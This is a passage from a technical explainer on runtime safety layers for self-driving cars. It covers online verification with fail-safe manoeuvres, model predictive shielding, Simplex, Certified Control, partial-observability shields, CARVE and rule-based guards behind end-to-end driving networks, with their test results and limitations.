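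Developers still have to choose numerical values for the assumptions. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find foreseeable values for a particular situation, update them as the situation develops and check them against the safety model's output (IEEE, 2024). The document is a recommended practice, so two manufacturers could follow it and still choose different values for how hard the car ahead might brake.

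An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, extends the standard to more scenarios and road users. IEEE has approved the draft, and the working group lists it as awaiting publication.

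## Online verification: a trajectory is admitted only with a proven way to stop

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety needs a new formula for each kind of traffic situation. In a method developed at the Technical University of Munich, the car instead computes an escape from its current situation several times a second. It may follow its planner's trajectory only up to a point from which it has a checked manoeuvre to a safe state, such as a standstill on the shoulder. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 as "Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents". Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tested a forerunner on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

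### One verification cycle

The check sits between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes, in the position of a post-posed shield. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle that runs each time the planner delivers a new trajectory:

1. Predict every position that lawful road users could occupy over the next few seconds.
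2. Find a first part of the planned trajectory that avoids all these positions.
3. Compute a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts where this part ends and avoids them too.
4. If both steps succeed, admit the first part together with the manoeuvre, and store the pair. If either fails, keep following the pair stored in the last cycle, including its fail-safe manoeuvre.

The prediction covers a whole region for each road user. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², and obeys a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). It could be anywhere from 6 to 13 metres ahead of its present position after one second, and anywhere from 6 to 41 metres ahead after three.

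TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* gives the prediction horizon as three to six seconds. The calculation is fast enough because it uses simplified models of cars and pedestrians. The modeled road users can move more freely than real ones, so the predicted region includes every position a real one could reach. These models are abstractions in the same sense as the water tank model.

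Planners usually consider only the most likely behaviour, for example that every other car keeps its speed. The predicted regions soon grow large enough to block the road, so a layer that checked each trajectory to its end would reject many of them. Checking only the first part avoids this. By the time the car reaches the end of that part, new measurements have usually ruled out many of the possibilities.

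Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, make the first part as long as possible, so that the car departs from its plan only at the last safe moment. At that point it must still be able to avoid a collision by braking or by moving into the next lane. The time it needs to change lanes is

t = √(2w / a) + δ,

where w is the sideways distance, a the sideways acceleration and δ the delay of the steering.

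For Pek and Althoff's test car, w = 3.5 metres, a = 8 m/s² and δ = 0.3 seconds, which gives 1.24 seconds. At 12 m/s, the car would travel about 15 metres towards a stationary obstacle in that time. Braking at 4 m/s² after the same delay would take almost 22 metres, so the car can get about 7 metres closer before it has to act if the next lane is free. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking needs less room than swerving.

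The layer tries braking first and swerves only if braking is not enough. Swerving uses grip that the tyres could otherwise use for braking. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve takes 4.8 m/s², then √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 m/s² remains for braking.

To save time, the layer plans the lengthwise and sideways motions separately. Planning each one is a convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is also the best solution, and a solver can find it quickly. In a complicated situation, planning the motions separately can make the layer fail to find a manoeuvre that is possible. It then rejects the new trajectory, and the car keeps to the stored one.

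### Safe from one cycle to the next

The proof that the car stays safe is an induction over cycles. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and does not move until the layer has admitted a trajectory. From then on, if a check succeeds, the car switches to the newly admitted trajectory. If a check fails, the previous one is still safe, because the prediction behind it already covered everything that other road users could lawfully have done in the meantime. The fail-safe manoeuvre ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, so the proof holds for any length of time.

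Solving a safety game would take far more work, because the solver would have to classify every distinct traffic situation, whereas the Munich layer checks one trajectory in the current situation. Pek and colleagues estimate that there are 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², distinct situations, allowing 20 values for each of 63 quantities that describe ten other road users, five lanes and the car itself.

The toy car shows how the shortcut works. With 5 cells left before the wall and a speed of 2, the controller requested speed 3, which would have put the car 2 cells from the wall at speed 3. To test the request, we simulate braking from there. The car slows to 2 and reaches the wall, then slows to 1 and hits it, so the request fails. With 6 cells left, the car stops at the wall without hitting it, so the request passes. Both results agree with the table from the backward search, but the simulation visited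 only a few states.

They agree because braking is the best response to a wall. In general, a successful check proves that the car will be in the winning region, but a check can fail merely because the layer's manoeuvre was not good enough. For instance, a layer that can only brake rejects trajectories from which the car could have swerved to safety. The method therefore gives up some permissiveness to avoid solving the game.

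### The same argument for learned policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses a backup in the same way to protect a robot with a learned policy. At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's next action and then up to N steps of a backup policy. If the simulated backup safely reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe forever, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise the backup policy acts from the current state, which the previous check showed to be recoverable. The computation needed for each check grows only linearly with N.

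The backup has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot to a safe resting point, and a simple controller then holds it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the shield simulates its behaviour before relying on it. For a car, the recovery policy might just brake hard. As *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a backup that stops the robot works only when the robot is far enough from the obstacle.

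Bastani tested the shield on a cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy trained on runs of 200 steps, and on runs of that length it kept the pole up without the shield and moved the cart farther than the shielded version did. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never safe, while the shielded one always was. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved, because it had to stay near a resting point.

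Bastani's method differs from the Munich method mainly in its model of the world. Bastani assumes exactly known, deterministic motion and accurate positions for all obstacles, so one simulated run is enough for the check. On a road, the check has to cover every lawful movement of the other vehicles.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of the robot's motion from data, so it can show only that a state is recoverable with high probability.

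### Test drives and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, ignoring a foam car in its lane. The verification layer let the BMW accelerate to about 10 m/s and then stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three cases.

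The car avoided a collision in every experiment. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that the car executed only safe trajectories, even with planners that used machine learning or actively ignored other road users. These tests show that a real car can follow the computed manoeuvres. They are weaker evidence about real traffic, because the experimenters programmed the behaviour of the moving road users.

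To measure how often the layer would intervene in ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim. A human drove, and the layer later checked the driver's steering and acceleration as if they came from a planner. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and rejected 101 (1.64%). Pek and Althoff then examined each rejection by hand.

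| Reason for rejection | Number | Situation really unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | yes |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | yes |
| Prediction ignored right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | no |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the map into a car park | 7 | no |

More than half of the rejections were therefore false alarms, but they made up only 0.9% of all checks. Most happened because the prediction included oncoming cars turning across the BMW's path even when those cars had to give way. Better maps and rules could fix this. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

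Since the layer never controlled the car on these drives, we can't tell from the recordings how other drivers would have reacted to its braking. A human driver's habits may also produce a different rate than a planner's would. TUM tested the published method in a simulation built from data that an autonomous vehicle collected in Munich. Althoff reports that the method prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

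### What other road users may do

The predictions depend on four assumptions: other vehicles do not exceed a maximum acceleration, do not drive backwards in a lane, stop accelerating once they reach a set speed, and change lanes only into one with the same direction of travel. If a driver violates one of these assumptions, the layer drops it for that driver alone.

This helps with the next prediction, but the stored manoeuvre was computed before the violation and may not account for it. If an oncoming car suddenly crosses into the BMW's lane, the proof no longer applies, and the layer needs a new manoeuvre, which it may not find. Pek and Althoff claim only that their car will not cause a collision, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does with its bounds on other drivers' behaviour. They also ignore vehicles following in the same lane, because those drivers must keep their distance.

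The proof also depends on the acceleration limits assumed for other vehicles. Pek and colleagues set the maximum to 8 m/s² in their simulations, while Pek and Althoff used 5 m/s² in the driving experiments. A normal car on a dry road can brake harder than 5 m/s², so a manoeuvre verified with the lower limit would not be proven safe against a real emergency stop.

The prediction can allow for errors in measured positions and speeds by starting from a larger region, but it does not allow for missed objects. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view.

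### Simplex: handing control to another driver

An older design, the Simplex architecture, keeps a complete second controller ready. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The paper traces the idea to engineers who wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

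*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for cars called Simplex-Drive. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally drives. The safe controller picks a velocity outside the velocity obstacles, which are the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision with another vehicle. A verified switching unit monitors the car and transfers control between the policy and the safe controller.

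Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and tested it on lane changes in dense simulated traffic. Simplex-Drive kept the car safe throughout, even when the learned policy would have taken it out of the safe states, and did not sacrifice driving performance.

Simplex, like the Munich method, needs a proof that its backup works. The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the car safe. However, engineers must prove in advance that the controller works in every situation where it might take over. In the Munich method, the backup manoeuvre only has to work in the current situation, and the verification layer proves this before admitting the trajectory.

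Once a Simplex controller takes over, it keeps reacting to what it observes, which is an advantage over a stored manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is a fixed path, so it is good enough only while the world stays within the prediction. The Munich car can leave the manoeuvre early, but only after the layer has admitted a new trajectory.

### When the verdict comes late

A correct check is of little use if its result arrives after the car has acted. Moller and colleagues at TUM therefore propose a safeguard that also monitors time. It runs on a small processor separate from the driving software and issues a negative verdict if no trajectory arrives within a set time. They cite a maximum response time of 100 milliseconds for autonomous vehicles, compared with 700 to 1,500 milliseconds for human drivers.

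Their prototype checks whether the car could physically follow a trajectory, for example whether its bends are too tight for the steering. The next table shows how long the check took on the embedded processor and on a much faster desktop computer.

| Time per check | Embedded processor | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Slowest | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |

The desktop was faster on average, but its slowest check took nine times as long as its average one. A guarantee has to hold for the slowest check, so the embedded processor is the better choice. Pek and Althoff's average of about 36 milliseconds for prediction and planning in recorded traffic fits into the 50 milliseconds available if the car replans 20 times a second, but a single slow calculation could still miss the deadline.

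Moller and colleagues' safeguard doesn't yet check for obstacles or have a fallback. When the researchers inserted artificial gaps between recorded trajectories, the safeguard detected and logged them but took no action. Messages between the two computers also arrived with varying delays, which would reduce the time left for a response.

In the Munich method, a late verification result reduces comfort but not safety, provided that the car treats a missing result as a rejection. The car keeps following the stored trajectory and begins the fail-safe manoeuvre when it is due if no new trajectory has been verified by then. Pek and colleagues propose storing the manoeuvre in redundant memory so that the car can still execute it if the computer that runs the check fails. Bastani similarly counts a check that runs out of time as "not recoverable".

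A late approval can also be dangerous. The new trajectory branches off the stored one at a particular place and time, and the car may have started braking before the approval arrives. The layer must then discard the approval and check a trajectory that starts from the car's actual state.

The guarantee is lost if the car follows every new trajectory until the check fails. At 20 m/s, a result that comes 0.1 seconds late lets the car travel 2 metres past the last point where it could have braked in time. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits a stationary obstacle at about 20 km/h. A Simplex monitor that switches too late causes the same problem.

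### Safe commands that fail the mission

A car can avoid every collision and never complete its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the runtime check to the task. In its version of highway-env, the simulator used for the highway shields, a car must pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a limited budget. The budget turns "reach the goal" into a safety property, as the 30-minute deadline did for the delivery drone.

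Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps of driving and mission progress. If any predicted step breaks a driving-safety limit or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

Tsai and Hariri gave the car faulty commands, such as routes that skipped a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times.

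| Method | Missions completed | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Prediction, driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Mission check, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission check with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex method, which Tsai and Hariri adapted from Simplex-Drive, did not help because the faulty commands were mostly safe to drive. Checking the mission without looking ahead did not help either, because although it detected many faults, it usually did so too late for the car to recover. Predicting one or two steps ahead raised the success rate to only 52% and 54%. Predicting four steps raised it to 72%, and longer predictions added almost nothing.

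The improvement also held for a learned driver. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a pretrained deep Q-network completed 28% of its missions on its own, 25% with the Simplex method and 75% with the mission check.

In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of feasible commands when it predicted four steps ahead and 2% when it predicted eight. The error rate did not rise or fall steadily with prediction length, so these figures are probably too noisy to determine the best setting.

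All 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed had already triggered the fallback. In 24 of them, the car also violated a driving-safety limit, often in dense traffic. The monitor had rejected a command without proving that slowing down in the lane would be safe. The Munich method requires that proof before the car starts a trajectory, so the car always has a manoeuvre it has already checked if the next trajectory is rejected.

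## Certified Control: an action is admitted only with sensor evidence

The Munich layer can prove a trajectory safe only if the car has detected every obstacle in view, and it cannot check whether the car has done so. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the driving software supply raw sensor readings as evidence for each action, and that a small checker admit the action only if the readings show it is safe.

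### Three requirements for a monitor

The trusted base of a system is the part that must work for the system to be safe. For an encrypted message, the trusted base is the software that encrypts and decrypts it, and the network can be unreliable or hostile without exposing the contents. A small trusted base is valuable because proving code correct takes a lot of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

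The Simplex architecture keeps a complex controller out of the trusted base by pairing it with a simple one. But both controllers usually rely on the same perception software, so that software stays in the base. Chow and colleagues argue that perception is the hardest part of a car to verify. Engineers use machine learning for it because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian, so there is no specification to prove the software against.

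An obvious remedy is to give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. Chow and colleagues liked this idea at first but gave it up, because they want a monitor to meet three requirements:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Honest:** it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
- **Sound:** it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, and does not merely make collisions less severe.

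Honesty is close to what the shield literature calls minimum interference. (The 2021 version of the paper, by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, uses "tolerant" for honest and "sensitive" for sound.)

A monitor can have any two of three properties: honesty, soundness and verifiability. Automatic emergency braking is honest because it rarely stops a car for nothing, but it is not sound because it may brake too late. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be honest and sound, but it depends on the car's full perception software, so nobody can verify the whole check. Achieving all three is difficult, for example in snow. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a fixed share of lidar points lie within the stopping distance. If the share is 10%, the monitor misses a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If it is much lower, snowflakes make the car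 brake on an empty road. A filter that tells snow from obstacles would help, but it would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

This argument rests on experience, not proof. A later design, Perception Simplex, tests it because its monitor has its own lidar detector with a mathematical guarantee. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in. In a simulation with an obstacle beside the car's lane, the car finished its route in only one of ten runs. The monitor is verifiable, and sound within narrow limits,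 but not honest, so the argument holds up fairly well.

### What the driving software has to submit

Certified Control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Multiplying two numbers is easy, for example, while finding the factors of a large number is hard. The procedure has five steps:

1. The driving software interprets the scene and chooses an action, using any algorithms it likes.
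2. It selects sensor readings that show the action to be safe.
3. It sends the monitor a certificate. This contains the action, the selected readings with the sensor's digital signature, and sometimes an interpretation, such as where the lane lines are.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and tests whether the readings support the action. Engineers fix this test, and the argument that passing it ensures safety, at design time.
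5. If the certificate passes, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

The trusted base now consists of the monitor, the sensors, the low-level controller and the actuators it drives. The perception and planning software can choose among the sensor readings but cannot alter or invent any.

### Lidar points for a clear lane

The main example is a certificate for driving straight ahead. A lidar reading is direct physical evidence, because the beam must have had a clear path to the point that reflected it. In the 2021 version, the monitor checks three things:

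- **Distance:** no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from top to bottom of the space the car needs.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points in a row, and between neighbouring rows, stay below fixed limits.

To see why this is enough, let x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ be the horizontal positions of the points in one row, and δ the largest gap allowed. The checks ensure that

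|x₀ − left| ≤ δ, |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, and |xₙ₋₁ − right| ≤ δ,

where "left" and "right" are the edges of the lane. Every stretch of the row wider than δ then contains at least one point. An obstacle wider than δ would have blocked that point's beam, and the reading would have been shorter than the stopping distance. With a similar argument for height, a valid certificate rules out any obstacle that is both wide enough and tall enough.

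Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their code performs these checks, and used an automated prover to confirm the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points. Their height limit appears to be slightly wrong. They add the spacing between rows to the distance a point may stray from its row, but one row can stray upwards while the next strays downwards. If rows are 20 centimetres apart and points stray by up to 5, an obstacle almost 30 centimetres tall could go unnoticed, while their formula gives 25. The error is easy to correct, but even a very small trusted base needs careful checking.

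The certificate can rule out smaller obstacles at short range than at long range. With one setting that Chow and colleagues describe, it rules out anything at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, it rules out only obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, which includes cars but not motorcycles. Such a certificate is about 3 kilobytes and takes tens of milliseconds to check. A finer setting needs more points and more time.

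The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. The driving software filtered out points with few neighbours as snowflakes, and the monitor accepted the remaining points. The researchers then changed the software so that it also removed plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The monitor has no snow filter of its own, but it rejected the resulting certificate because the gap in it was too wide. Neither version of the paper gives error rates, so these tests show only that the idea can work.

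The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produced the certificates. Jackson and colleagues cut the monitor to 32 lines, partly by leaving the sorting of the points to the driving software. They had not implemented the signatures, so faulty software could still generate false points. Timing tests suggest that signing is practical. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between sensor and monitor, but 506 milliseconds with RSA, a common public-key method.

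The certificate has other gaps. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss the arm of a parking barrier that falls between two rows of the scan. Each certificate also covers a single moment, so the check does not catch an oncoming car just beyond the stopping distance. If a bug stops the software from assembling a good certificate, the car may brake on a clear road. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is a problem where stopping is risky.

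### Lane lines are harder to prove

Evidence for a lane line is weaker because a lane line is a social convention. For a lane certificate, the software submits a camera image and two curves as the proposed lane boundaries. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses simple image processing to check that the image has bright lines or edges along them.

Chow and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The monitor caught several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within seconds. It also rejected correct lanes when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car.

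A more dangerous error is to mistake a bright reflection on a concrete barrier for a lane line, which apparently made a Tesla steer towards a barrier. To catch this, another certificate adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. The monitor rejected the certificate in a test where one line was tape on a raised platform. But the driving software also estimates where the ground is, and it supplies no evidence for that estimate. The ground-estimation algorithm therefore remains in the trusted base, and it works poorly on steep or uneven roads.

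### When one error defeats both layers

A shield's proof applies to the state the shield receives, which may differ from the actual state of the road. Suppose the planner's perception and the safety layer's perception each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both layers miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. If both layers use the same camera and low sun causes every miss, they fail together once in 10,000 encounters, and the safety layer catches none of the planner's misses.

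*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, points out that a safety filter can repeat the planner's error if it shares the planner's corrupted camera stream, map or internal state. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The survey recommends layers with partly independent observations and models. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback, so a layer that has missed a cyclist might swerve into the cyclist's path.

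Bansal and colleagues prove a version of this for software faults. Suppose the main obstacle detector uses the output of an early processing step, and a fault in that step makes the detector fail. An independent safety layer stops the error from reaching the planner. If the layer also uses that output, the error reaches the planner with probability p·q, where p is the chance that the fault spreads to the layer and q is the chance that a detection error spreads to the planner. They conclude that a safety layer must never use anything upstream of the component it guards.

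They do let it use the main software's lane detection, which raised the number of completed runs in their test from one in ten to seven in ten. They count lane detection as independent because neither detector uses the other's output. But in their test both outputs came from one neural network with the same camera and lidar inputs, so one bad input could plausibly make both wrong. The same concern applies to layers that rely on an end-to-end driving network's own description of the scene.

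*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) instead uses a monitor that compares several perception models and excludes any that is inconsistent with the others. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that calibrating a model's probabilities cannot make up for variables missing from the model.

Certified Control protects against errors in the perception software, but a signature shows only where a reading came from. If the lidar returns a false distance, the monitor receives a false reading with a valid signature.

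### Shielding every state the agent may be in

The formal literature has an answer for agents that cannot observe their state exactly. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, a paper for a 2023 conference, build shields that track the set B of all states the agent may be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }.

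The shield allows an action only if every observation that may follow leads to a winning set, which is a set of states where a single policy is safe starting from any of them. It is not enough for each state to have its own safe policy. For example, if a robot must step left or right and knows that one side has a pit, but not which, it has no step that is safe in both cases, even though each case has a safe step.

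Like the water tank's abstraction, the shield's model must include every transition the real system can make, but it needs no probabilities. Even the smallest test problem, with 37 states, has 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) possible sets of states. A solver computed each shield in 2 to 167 seconds without listing them all.

Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six small grid tasks, such as reaching a door while evading a faster robot. The table shows how often agents broke the safety rule, averaged over the tasks. Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. For the last two rows, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 episodes.

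| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent given the set of possible states but no shield was still unsafe. Shielded agents mostly learned faster, but the shield does not lead them to the goal. In the evasion task, an agent choosing at random among the allowed actions reached the door only 8% of the time. Uncertainty about the state can also leave an agent with few allowed actions. At one point in that task, the shield blocked two directions, and the agent scanned the grid, which reduced the number of possible states.

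The largest task had 5,976 states, far fewer than traffic would need. For a car, though, the harder problem is deciding which observations each state can produce. If the model assumes that the camera always detects a visible pedestrian, a single missed detection rules the pedestrian out, and the shield may let the car drive on. If the model allows the camera to miss any pedestrian indefinitely, a pedestrian can never be ruled out, and the car may never move. An engineer could assume that the camera misses a pedestrian for at most a few frames in a row, but would need evidence for that limit. The method handles known uncertainty rigorously, but it still depends on an assumption about how perception can fail.

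### CARVE: what would make the manoeuvre lawful

Certificates can also help when a check is too strict. Suppose the gap a car would merge into is slightly shorter than its rules require. A shield rejects the manoeuvre, but human drivers often resolve such situations by one of them slowing down a little. *CARVE* (Wang, June 2026) describes a layer that searches for a small change of this kind after a shield vetoes an action.

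CARVE first finds the most important rule that the manoeuvre breaks. It then searches a fixed list of changes, such as the ego vehicle waiting or another car slowing down, for a low-effort combination that satisfies all the rules. The certificate records the broken rule, the changes, who would have to make them, how the effort is divided, and what the ego vehicle can do alone if the other road user does not cooperate.

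The layer may ask road user j to reduce speed by at most

Bⱼ = β · min(|aⱼ| · T, vⱼ),

where aⱼ is the road user's braking limit, vⱼ its speed and T a period of 5 seconds. The factor β is 0 for road users with priority, 0.5 for those with equal rights and 0.8 for those who must give way. A car with priority therefore never receives a request. A car that must give way, travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² may have to slow by up to 8 m/s, which is hardly a small favour, although the search favours cheaper changes.

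CARVE does not predict whether the other driver will agree. It can send a request by radio, or the planner can watch for the change and proceed if it comes. The certificate is much more useful to the planner than a yes-or-no veto because it gives a condition under which the manoeuvre would be allowed. Engineers can also use it later to check who was supposed to do what.

Wang tested CARVE on 589 recorded traffic conflicts in which the rules had vetoed the manoeuvre. The ego vehicle could resolve 211 of them by changing only its own behaviour. CARVE found an acceptable change in 581, including 370 of the 378 that human drivers had resolved but the ego vehicle could not resolve alone. It never made a request to a road user with priority. Without the factor β, it accepted every case but made 14 such requests. In a separate test of 400 unsafe or unlawful manoeuvres, CARVE rejected them all.

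CARVE's weak point is the fallback. Of the 574 certificates that relied on another road user, only 204 included an action the ego vehicle could take alone. Those 204 and the 7 certificates that involved only the ego vehicle make up the 211 cases it could have resolved without help. The 370 manoeuvres that CARVE rescued therefore had no such fallback, and the car would have to keep monitoring the situation and repeat the check. A follow-up, *CARVE-Q* (2026), accepts a certificate only if the ego vehicle has a fallback it can carry out alone. If "fallback" means the same in both papers, this rule would exclude all 370.

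The recorded drivers also could not react to the ego vehicle's requests, so the test does not show how often real drivers would cooperate. In 402 of the 589 cases, Wang inferred the right of way from the scene's geometry because the map did not specify it. Unlike Certified Control's certificates, CARVE's contain no sensor evidence, so they depend on the car's perception software.

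## End-to-end driving networks: a research guard and Waymo's validation layer

An end-to-end driving network is a single model that turns sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. It replaces the usual chain of perception, prediction and planning programs. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for self-driving cars, argues that using one model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and handles real traffic better. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

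The drawback is that the network contains no rule that an engineer could look up or correct. It learns patterns, often from recorded driving, so it may drive well on familiar roads and still run a red light when the scene looks unusual. Retraining may remove one fault and introduce another. A separate check enforces the few rules that engineers can write down and leaves the network unchanged.

### SafetyNet's fallback layer

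*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) ran an early version of this check on the streets of San Francisco. It put a rule-based "fallback layer" behind a neural planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. The planner was not end-to-end, because ordinary perception software supplied it with objects, traffic lights and a map.

The layer tests each planned trajectory in three ways:

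- **Physics:** the acceleration, the bends and the steering movements must stay within limits that the engineers found in vehicle tests.
- **Law:** the car must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions:** the car must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, follow too closely or let the time to collision get too short.

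If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates simple trajectories along the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It tests them the same way and picks the one closest to the planner's proposal.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
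| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, and the rate stayed low even when the guard was paired with poor planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles include every case in which the car came within 5 centimetres of something, but that rate would still be far too high for a driverless car.

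Vitelli and colleagues trace most of the remaining failures to the layer, which did not limit how close the car could get to the edge of its lane or fully account for uncertainty about other drivers' behaviour. In one simulated failure, the car was already near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. The Munich method guards against this by checking an escape manoeuvre before the car needs it. SafetyNet looks for a fallback only after rejecting a trajectory, with no proof that any candidate will pass.

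On more than 150 miles of public roads, with safety drivers on board, the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

### Five rules behind a frozen network

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (August 2026) applies the idea to a real end-to-end network, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), which predicts a path and a target speed from camera, lidar and radar data. The guard corrects only the final command, without retraining the network. The command consists of two numbers from −1 to 1, u for braking and throttle (−1 is full brake, 1 is full throttle) and s for steering.

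| Rule | What it prevents | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | driving into an obstacle on the planned path | u |
| Speed | exceeding the urban speed limit | u |
| Red light | entering a junction on red | u |
| Pedestrian | failing to yield to someone in or about to enter the crossing area ahead | u |
| Steering | turning too sharply for the current speed | s |

The guard has no perception software of its own. It uses data available when the network runs: a list of detected objects, a labelled overhead map of the scene, the radar returns, and the waypoints of TFv6's planned path.

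The waypoints matter most for the collision rule. The guard draws a corridor around the planned path and checks only for obstacles inside it. If it checked a fixed box ahead of the car, it would also stop for parked vehicles at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on a bend. When the waypoints show that TFv6 is already steering around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre.

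For an obstacle moving in the same direction, the required gap is

d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·δ,

where v and w are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, a and b are their assumed braking rates, and δ is the braking delay. This is the distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety without the term for a car that accelerates before it brakes. The omission is reasonable here because the guard blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle is on the path and not clearly pulling away.

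The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit on the command. The guard first computes the highest speed from which the car could still stop within the distance d to the stop line, less a buffer:

v_stop = √(2·a·d).

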